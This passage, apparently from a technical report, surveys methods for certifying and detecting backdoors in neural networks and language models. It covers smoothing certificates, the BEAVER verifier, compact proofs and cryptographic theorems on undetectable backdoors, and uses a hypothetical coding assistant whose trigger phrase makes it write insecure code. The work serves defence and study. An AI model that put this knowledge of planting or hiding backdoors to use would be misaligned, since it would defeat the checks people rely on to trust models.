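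Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this to images of the digits 1 and 7 in pure black and white. Their noise flips each pixel and each label with a probability of 10%. If 95% of the networks vote for "7", at least 55% must still do so after an attacker flips one pixel or label. The majority needed for a guarantee rises from about 94.4% against one change to 99.4% against two and 99.93% against three.

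Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 two-layer networks on 100 images. They could guarantee a correct answer for 36% of test images if the attacker changed at most two values in total across the training data and the test image. They concluded that existing smoothing methods had "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses noise that shifts every pixel slightly, which suits faint patterns spread over an image. If the combined size of the attacker's patterns is below a limit R, it guarantees with high probability that the vote gives a test image the same label whether or not those patterns were in the training data. This holds even if the test image carries a pattern. For r poisoned images with patterns of size 0.1 each, the combined size is 0.1 × √r, so 100 such images reach a limit of 1. The comparison keeps the attacker's labels in both cases, so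 the guarantee covers the effect of the patterns but not that of the wrong labels.

The method needed 1,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 200 for ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. With a one-pixel trigger, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.7% to 92.6% on MNIST, from 59.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.0% to 91.6% on ImageNette. Low coverage is a bigger problem than these losses. With a trigger of size 0.1, Weber and colleagues could certify correct answers for only 23.5% of the triggered images that fooled an ordinary network on MNIST, 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on ImageNette. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger triggers but reduces the share of images certified against small ones.

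Smoothing cannot certify a downloaded model, because it requires control of the training. It also assumes that the attack comes through the data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys backdoors built into a network's architecture. In one experiment it cites, such a backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. If every network in the vote had the same compromised architecture, smoothing the training data would not help.

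### Successors and language models

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends smoothing to a wider range of training methods. Differential privacy uses randomness to limit how much a small change in the data can affect the result. If a label has probability p before a permitted change, its probability afterwards is at least

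> e^(−ε)(p − δ)

where ε and δ describe how strict the limit is. With p = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the label keeps a probability of at least 0.57 and still wins. The method can combine one such limit for training with another for the test image, even when the two use different kinds of randomness. This removes a real restriction, because earlier certificates needed simple training procedures or narrow assumptions about the attack. But the experiments still use only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

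Limited certificates exist for language models. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, used as classifiers that label a text's sentiment, toxicity or topic. The method adds noise to some of the weights during fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and then makes 20 noisy copies of the model. It searches each incoming text for passages where small edits change the output most, scrambles those passages more than the rest and combines the copies' votes.

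The certificate says that, with a stated confidence, the vote gives the right label even if a trigger has changed up to a certain share of the tokens. For a trigger of m tokens, the condition is

> p − (1 − ωᵐ) > 0.5

where p is a lower bound on the winning label's probability and ω is the chance of scrambling each trigger token. With ω = 0.9 and m = 3, p must exceed 0.77.

This guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the search has found the trigger, since the formula uses the higher scrambling rate that applies only to suspicious passages. The second is that, on text without a trigger, the smoothed model gives the same answers as an unpoisoned model. A user can check the second assumption directly only with a clean model, and would then hardly need the certificate.

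He and colleagues report that the certificates hold for changes to 29% to 37% of tokens on average, depending on the dataset. Yet the strongest attack they tested still succeeded 37% to 45% of the time on BERT-base, a small language model, and 24% to 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B. The defence reduces the danger, but these success rates are too high to treat the model as safe. The certificate also covers only single predictions, so it doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. No published certificate appears to show this for a model that writes free text.

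### What each certificate assumes

The certificates make different assumptions about the trigger's form and size, its target and its success rate.

| Certificate | Trigger form | Trigger size | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Sun | One stamp, in the same place on every image | 3 × 3 pixels in the tests | One stated label per run | At least θ, set to 80% or 90% |
| Sun and colleagues | One stamp, in the same place on every image | 3 × 3 pixels in the digit tests | Any single label | All but k test images |
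| Xiang and colleagues | One trigger that withstands noise | Below a limit set by the noise and the trigger's robustness | Any single label | At least 90% in the main tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Any changes to pixels or labels | Two changes in total for the 36% result | Any label | None, because it covers single predictions |
| Weber and colleagues | Patterns added to training images | Combined size below R | Any label | None, because it covers single predictions |
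| He and colleagues | Tokens inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped | A stated share of the text | Any label | None, because it covers single predictions |

Relaxing an assumption makes a certificate more useful but harder to obtain. When Pham and Sun lowered θ from 0.9 to 0.8 with samples of five images, the share of samples they had to show were safe rose from 41% to 67%, and more of their runs timed out.

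All these methods also rely on the network choosing from a short list of labels, which makes a bad output easy to define. A certificate for the coding assistant could describe the form and size of the "Alder Street release" trigger. But the payload is free text, so the certificate would also need a way to bound the model's output.

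## Proofs about what a language model will output

A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer, although it has no short list of labels to check. Since late 2025, researchers have used these probabilities to prove facts about models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each proof covers the answers to only one prompt, so it does not establish that a model has no backdoor, which is a claim about all prompts.

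### Bounding the answers to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier of the same name, first released in December 2025 and since revised. The verifier takes a model, a prompt and a checker, which is a program that passes or fails a complete answer. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's answer will pass.

The possible answers form a tree. It starts from the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and an answer is complete when the model produces a special end token. The probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

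> μ(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable branch it has not yet settled. If the branch is a complete answer, the checker passes or fails it. If not, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token and adds those branches to the tree. The lower bound is the total probability of the answers that have passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. Both bounds are correct at every step, because the lower bound counts all unsettled branches as failing and the upper bound counts them all as passing.

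A toy coding assistant has three tokens: "check" (verify the user's login), "read" (read the customer database) and "end". The checker rejects any program that reads the database before it checks the login. BEAVER stops when every unsettled branch has a probability of 0.05 or less.

| Step | Most probable open branch | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 1.00 | New branches: check 0.80, end 0.12, read 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
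| 2 | check | 0.80 | New branches: read 0.40, end 0.36, check 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | check, read | 0.40 | New branches: end 0.32, read 0.04, check 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | check, end | 0.36 | Passes | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | check, read, end | 0.32 | Passes | 0.68 | 1 |
| 6 | end | 0.12 | Passes, because it reads nothing | 0.80 | 1 |
| 7 | read | 0.08 | New branches: end 0.06, read 0.01, check 0.01 | 0.80 | 1 |
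| 8 | read, end | 0.06 | Fails | 0.80 | 0.94 |

After four runs of the model, the probability of a pass lies between 0.80 and 0.94. The gap of 0.14 is the combined probability of five unsettled branches. With a checker like this one, no later token can repair a program that reads the database first, so BEAVER can mark the whole "read" branch as failed at step 7. This avoids one run of the model and lowers the upper bound to 0.92.

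Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER's. A partial answer never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so any method of this kind must expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

### Results for models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

The experiments used five models with public weights and 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

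- **Privacy.** The prompt lists five people's email addresses from the archive of the collapsed company Enron and asks for a sixth. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Code.** The model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. An answer fails if it matches one of 64 patterns of insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model continues a sentence, and an answer fails if a classifier rates any opening part of it as toxic.

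Each request came with hostile instructions, such as an order never to refuse. Answers could be up to 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others. A prompt is "risky" if the upper bound is below 0.9, which proves that the model fails more than 10% of the time. It is "safe" if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and otherwise "open", like the toy prompt above.

| Model | Privacy (risky / safe / open) | Code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
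|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a method that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the model runs. On code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. BEAVER processed 300 prompts in less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two for the largest model.

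These are real proofs about large models, but a model can fail one time in ten and still count as "safe". The length limit matters even more for a coding assistant, because 32 tokens is only a few lines of code and the guarantee doesn't cover an insecure line after that. Longer answers have many more branches, and Wadhwa and colleagues name this growth as a main limitation.

The bounds also depend on how the program picks tokens. The main results use the model's own probabilities (temperature 1), but many products are set to pick the more likely tokens even more often. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B with a typical product setting, the number of open code prompts fell from 144 to 9 and the number of safe ones rose from 53 to 189. Rounding has a smaller effect. It makes the probabilities vary slightly from run to run, and three to six of 300 verdicts differed between two runs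 with identical settings.

It is harder to prove what a model will output if it writes out its reasoning before answering. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER only on the answer that followed. In one 30-billion-parameter model, 164 pieces of reasoning contained draft code that passed the checker, but BEAVER proved that the answers following 80 of them were risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line. The bounds are exact only for the sampled reasoning, not for other reasoning the model might have written.

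### A bound that works in one direction

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful answers only. They compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt, and use the difference to steer the search towards branches that look likely to turn harmful. Each harmful answer found adds its probability to a running total. If p is the true probability of harm, then

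> total probability of the harmful answers found ≤ p

This holds even if the steering is poor, because part of a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the whole.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a low temperature, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 8.6% for the probability of one. The search proved that this probability is at least 5.75 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

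The exact bound can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful answers. The only upper bound comes from sampling and holds with a stated confidence. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the method of Nazeri and colleagues on 200 combinations of model and prompt, using their own implementation of the Nazeri method. BEAVER proved 92 combinations risky and 43 safe, while the other method proved 51 risky and none safe.

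The formal claim can put a bound as small as 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability of an unacceptable answer, but it can't rule the answer out. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so at temperature 1 even an honestly trained model has some chance of writing any insecure program.

### From one prompt to all prompts

Let P(x) be the probability that the answer to prompt x passes the checker, and let η be the failure rate that the examiner will accept. BEAVER can prove that P(x) ≥ 1 − η for one chosen x. The absence of a backdoor requires much more:

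> for every x in X and every t in T: P(x ⊕ t) ≥ 1 − η

If an examiner already suspected the phrase "Alder Street release", BEAVER would be an excellent way to test it. With the phrase in the request, insecure code would be among the most probable answers, and the upper bound would soon fall. But BEAVER cannot suggest the phrase, and on requests without it, the assistant could receive "safe" verdicts indefinitely.

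Wadhwa and colleagues partly close the gap by sampling prompts. For the code task, they paired each of 32 requests with 128 sets of hostile instructions, then drew 300 of the resulting 4,096 prompts at random. BEAVER found Llama-3.3-70B risky on 155 of them. With 95% confidence, it would find the model risky on between 45.9% and 57.4% of all 4,096. The lower figure is also a minimum for the true share of risky prompts, which could exceed the upper figure because the count treats prompts BEAVER left undecided as not risky.

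Across the five models, the lowest guaranteed share was 42.6% for privacy, 27.1% for code and 13.8% for toxicity. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but its detailed results support that figure only for privacy.

A certificate like this is strong evidence that a model is unsafe under known attacks, but little evidence of whether an attacker has given it a backdoor with a deliberately rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. If the sample misses the trigger, a model with the backdoor could receive the same certificate as one without it. A collection built from known attacks may not contain the trigger either.

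More computing time doesn't solve this. At the reported speed of about 4.7 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check all 4,096 code prompts in a little over five hours, which would remove the sampling error but would not test any new triggers. Testing a single request with each of the ten billion possible two-token triggers would take about 1,500 years.

BEAVER may be better suited to secret loyalties, where the fault can be a difference in rates between similar requests. An examiner could run it on the same request for two customers, and intervals that don't overlap would prove that the model treats them differently. CrowdStrike found a difference of about eight percentage points in DeepSeek's code. BEAVER's intervals on code averaged 25 points wide for Qwen3-4B at temperature 1, which is too wide for a difference that small, but about one point wide with the typical product setting. Someone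 would still have to choose which customers to compare.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound method that only queries the model must, in the worst case, query every input. If a verifier skips a single prompt, another model could give the same answers everywhere else and misbehave on that one. To cover all prompts with less work, a proof has to use the weights or some known structure in the network.

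### Proofs that use the transformer's structure

One way forward is to improve the bounds on attention. In the earlier example with two scores between −1 and 1, simple bounds allowed an attention weight of 3.69 although the true maximum is 0.88. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact extreme of any weighted average that attention computes from such ranges. It always occurs with every score at one end of its range. In the example, the first score is 1 and the second is −1, so the weight is

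> e / (e + e⁻¹) = 0.88

With K tokens, there are 2ᴷ ways to choose the ends. If the tokens are sorted by the values being averaged, only K + 1 of those choices need to be checked to find the extreme. For 128 tokens, there are 129 candidates instead of about 10³⁸.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on image classifiers with a single transformer block, which is one round of attention and further processing. For a model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the share of correctly classified images with a proof covering pixel changes of up to 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a model that classifies all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also prove that no method can get tighter bounds from separate score ranges alone, so further gains must come from other information, such as how the scores depend on one another.

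Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) verified small text classifiers in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*. They enclosed the numbers that represent each word in a box that also contains the numbers for related words, then tried to prove that no combination of substitutions changes the answer. For income prediction, they proved this for swaps of gender-related words on every test sentence with an eight-block model, but on only 20% of sentences with a ten-block model. They read the drop as a sign that the larger model may be less fair. But their verifier can fail to prove something true, so looser bounds in the deeper network could also explain the drop.

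In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) work mainly on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One layer at a time, they bound how much part of the model can differ from a simpler network used to interpret it when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. For each layer, they draw a new region around the activations that the reworded sentences produce, because current verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The results for separate layers therefore don't combine into a proof about GPT-2's output.

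Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a set of states with weighted moves between them, because standard algorithms can check properties of automata. Their conversion fills a table with the network's output for every pairing of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, beginnings and endings of up to two tokens require about 10²⁰ entries. The theory covers a one-layer transformer, and they have not yet run the method on a real model.

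### Compact proofs from an explanation of the network

If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove something about all its inputs without running them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. The networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can run all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) in about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, which gives the exact average accuracy, 99.92%.

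The weights implement a simple procedure. Each network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, copies what it attends to, and largely ignores the order. A proof can therefore bound the result for many sequences at once by checking simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. This cut the work by a factor of roughly four million, to about 2²⁵ operations, and still proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relied more heavily on this explanation of the weights took 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy.

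A mistaken explanation weakens the bound but cannot make such a proof false, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is. Assuming the worst also makes larger networks difficult, because parts of their weights look like noise. The actual effects of these parts are small, but their worst-case effects add up until the bound becomes useless.

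Compact proofs cover every input, as a proof that a model has no backdoor must, but Gross and colleagues prove only a minimum average accuracy. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it does not rule out a backdoor triggered by one particular sequence.

Researchers originally had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct them from a crosscoder, an extra network that expresses activations across many layers as combinations of simpler features. Its experiments mainly use a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The method gave informative bounds within single layers, but the errors were too large to give a useful bound on the whole model.

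The table gives the largest model that each method has reached, or the main one where noted, and the inputs that the results cover.

| Source | Model | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | Answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | A minimum probability of harm for one prompt |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2 for the main proofs, one layer at a time | Rewordings of one sentence |
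| *Interactions between crosscoder features* | 33 million parameters in the main experiments, within single layers | Average performance on a dataset |
| Chen and colleagues | Text classifier with 10 blocks | Word substitutions in one sentence |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | Image classifier with 1 block | Small changes to one image |
| Gross and colleagues | 1 layer, 64-token vocabulary | Average accuracy over all inputs |
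| Agarwal and colleagues | Theory only, for 1 layer | Strings up to a chosen length |

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers still expect formal proof to become central to AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

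For the coding assistant, we could apply this idea to each program it writes instead of to its weights. The specification might require that no path through the program reaches the customer database without a login check, and the company would accept only programs that come with a proof of this. The assistant could still contain the "Alder Street release" backdoor, but a program without the check would have no valid proof, so the company would reject it even if nobody had found the trigger.

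The protection covers only what is in the specification. An attacker could choose a different payload that the specification does not cover, such as a weak method of storing passwords. A secretly loyal assistant could recommend its favoured supplier in programs that meet every security requirement.

Andrew Dickson takes this kind of objection further in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world accurately. Nobody has a precise enough model of people, organisms or economies, or enough data about their starting conditions, to support a strong guarantee. The objection is weaker for software, because a programming language has exact rules that a proof can use, and much stronger for an assistant that gives medical or political advice.

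In 2026, AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check, so the labour of finding proofs is a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. This helps the advocates wherever the specification is precise, especially for verified software. It does little to answer Dickson, whose doubts are about the world model and the specification rather than the proof.

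Better provers also don't guarantee a proof about the network itself. The broad claim that no trigger causes harm is often false, even for honestly trained models, and then it can't be proved. When it is true, the shortest proof may still be too long to write down or check if the weights contain too much of the unexplained noise that Gross and colleagues found. No published proof, by people or by AI, appears to establish that a full-size language model is free of backdoors.

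## Mathematical limits on detecting a backdoor in a finished model

Better verifiers may one day handle much larger networks, but cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no fast method can determine whether the model has a backdoor, even if the examiner can read every weight. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and none covers a language model trained in the ordinary way.

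### What "undetectable" means

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and trains a model honestly if the coin lands heads, or with a backdoor if it lands tails. An examiner receives the finished model and has to guess how the coin landed. A blind guess is right half the time, so a useful test must be right more often.

Honest and backdoored training are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient examiner can do noticeably better than a blind guess at which one produced a given model. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its cube. An examiner with unlimited time might still tell them apart.

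Statistical indistinguishability is a stronger property because it holds even against examiners with unlimited computing power. It is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap any test can achieve between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of honest models it flags. If the distance is 0.1, a test might flag 55% of backdoored models and 45% of honest ones. When a fair coin decides which kind of model an examiner receives, no examiner can guess correctly more than 55% of the time.

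*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* uses the computational version to define two properties. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient examiner with black-box access can tell the two kinds of model apart, and white-box undetectable if no efficient examiner with white-box access can.

### What the theorems cover

The 2022 paper proved one black-box theorem and two white-box theorems. Two later papers added white-box theorems for other models: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

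| Source | Models covered | What the examiner sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Secure digital signatures exist |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network is hard |
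| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network that its developer obfuscates after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with three restrictions | Weights | None for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for the key's value |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find an unusually short step between two of its points. Random Fourier features are a fixed set of random functions that transform the data before a simple classifier learns from it.

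The black-box theorem, the broadest of these results, shows that an efficient examiner who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot find an input on which they differ. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

White-box theorems are harder to prove and cover fewer models. Kalavasis and colleagues proved one that holds for any training method, but only if the developer then obfuscates the network, which means scrambling it so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent networks it came from. They extend the idea to language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is far from practical. The theorem also compares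 backdoored models with honest models that are also obfuscated, so a buyer could avoid this situation by refusing obfuscated models.

### Why new tests would not help

The proof of the lattice-based theorem of 2022 shows how to turn any fast test for the backdoors it describes into a fast method for solving lattice problems. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no such test can exist. The conversion uses only the test's verdicts, so it applies to statistical scans, detectors that are themselves neural networks and methods that nobody has thought of yet.

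The cryptographic theorems apply to the typical output of a training procedure, whereas the NP-completeness of verification concerns only the hardest networks. A test that flagged even a modest share of backdoored models, and flagged honestly trained models less often, would contradict the theorems.

Undetectable backdoors also limit formal verification. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that no slight change to an input can fool, and a fast, sound verifier can prove this for 90% of them. Suppose also that an attacker can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor that lets slight changes flip the answer. A sound verifier never proves a false claim, so it would never prove the backdoored models robust. Running it would then distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. If such a backdoor is possible, any fast,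 sound verifier must therefore fail to prove robustness for almost all the honest models too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* describes this as a "significant roadblock" to certifying robustness, and the argument extends to robust training methods that do not exist yet.

These limits do not contradict the successful proofs about small networks. Those networks were trained by other procedures, and many are small enough for a slow search to finish.

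### Weights that are statistically close

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues went beyond efficient examiners. Their theorem covers feedforward networks, in which data passes straight from one layer to the next, with three restrictions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes this table.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither push close points far apart nor squeeze distant points together.
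- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in an image file.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights is at most about

> √(m/n)

if we ignore constants and a logarithmic factor. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1. An examiner with unlimited computing power would then guess correctly about 55% of the time. The bound is nearly exact, because Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple, fast test that gains an edge of about this size. The finished weights thus contain a faint trace of the tampering, and almost all the evidence lies in how the developer ran the training.

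This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but the proof that the backdoor gives the key's holder an advantage does. For any input, the holder can produce a second, distant input that the network maps to almost the same output. If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

Such a backdoor could do harm in a system that compares images, by making it treat two different pictures as a match. The key only makes the network treat two inputs alike. It does not trigger a payload that the attacker chose in advance, as the phrase "Alder Street release" does in the coding assistant. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could get stronger control.

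In principle, exhaustive search would find the close pairs, and the key would then give its holder no advantage. But the search would not reveal whether anyone had planted a backdoor, because honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, much as ordinary classifiers contain the "natural backdoors" that Tao and colleagues found. The theorem implies that the pairs are just as hard to find in honest networks as in backdoored ones.

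### How far these results reach

The restrictions exclude most networks in use. An ordinary image classifier ends by reducing its internal numbers to a short list of labels, which squeezes distant points together and breaks the second restriction. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a model that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers rather than labels. Its first layer reduces 784 inputs to 256. For those sizes, the rough formula gives a distance of 0.57, which would allow an examiner to be right up to 79% of the time, so the theorem guarantees little about this model. The researchers left the exact figure for future work.

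Language models are even further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because they normally learn their first layer from data, and the theorem requires a first layer of random numbers that training doesn't change. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other 2026 papers on backdoors in more practical image classifiers. One proves that its backdoors are computationally undetectable, and the other reports that its backdoors survived several defences. No comparable theorem appears to exist for a language model trained in the ordinary way.

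Undetectable tampering may also be useless to the attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key's holder can achieve with what an efficient outsider can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the key helps. The proof that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is undetectable still holds, but the backdoor's strength is less than 1 because an outsider can efficiently produce more effective misleading inputs than the key provides.

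Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor does much better in tests on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, where the key produced outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pairs from three search methods. At that strength, however, the weights are no longer statistically close to honest ones. The researchers consider it plausible that no efficient test could tell them apart, but they haven't proved it.

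A weaker objection is that the theorems assume certain cryptographic problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The lattice assumptions, however, have been studied intensely because new encryption standards depend on related ones. A more practical concern is that the theorems describe how difficulty grows with a model's size, but not how many hours an examiner would need for a particular network.

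The theorems rule out a fast detector that works on every kind of network, as long as their assumptions hold. Given the limits above, they don't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. A detector for these models would have to exploit something specific about how they are built or trained.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

The defender's task becomes easier if the question is about one input instead of the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has full access to a model and must decide whether the input that has just arrived is the trigger. They set this up as a game:

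1. The attacker chooses an honest yes/no classifier from a known class, along with the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the honest one on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest classifier with an ordinary input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

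The second step imposes a limit that real attackers don't face, since they can choose their own trigger phrase. Christiano and colleagues include it because the attacker would otherwise win too easily.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, but no such rule says yes to 3 and no to 5. The defender's chance of failure is proportional to

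> d × ε

until it reaches 50%, the rate for blind guessing. The defender can therefore become almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to train new classifiers on small random samples of the suspect classifier's answers, let them vote on the input, and reject the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect classifier. A small enough sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new classifiers tend to give the unaltered answer. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the constants in the proof give a failure rate of about 1.5%.

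Random testing is unlikely to find rare triggers, but their rarity helps the defender here. A classifier that changes its answer on very few inputs must be unusual for its class, and the new classifiers are unlikely to make the same change. However, large neural networks have a very large VC dimension, and this general strategy takes exponential time.

For defenders with realistic computing power, the answer depends on the class:

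- **Efficiently learnable classes.** If a fast algorithm can learn any classifier in the class from examples, the defender can use it to run the voting strategy quickly.
- **Decision trees of moderate size.** A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count how many questions the tree asks before it answers.
- **Circuits of moderate size.** No efficient defence exists for this class, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Circuits can carry out any computation of reasonable length, including that of a large neural network.

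The defence for decision trees works because each further question halves the share of inputs that reach a given endpoint. Suppose a backdoor changes the output for one input in a trillion, or about 1 in 2⁴⁰. The trigger's paths through the honest and backdoored trees must then total at least 40 questions, so at least one path has 20 or more. In an honest tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of inputs have paths that long. A trigger will therefore nearly always stand out by its long path through the backdoored tree.

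This defence examines the model's mechanism and needs no training data. Christiano and colleagues would like similar defences for richer classes but have few examples. They don't know, for instance, whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits.

The negative result concerns circuits as a class, so it doesn't show that a typical trained network is indefensible. Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, though they think it could produce networks that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Information about how a model was made can also make an otherwise impossible detection problem easy. They note, for example, that a defender with the secret number used to build the circuit could easily find the trigger.

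### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might try to neutralise a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* analyses one such defence, which adds random noise to each input before the model processes it. This works only if the defender knows how much a trigger can change an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the noisy copies all lie close to the original input, and a malicious model may be wrong everywhere in that neighbourhood.

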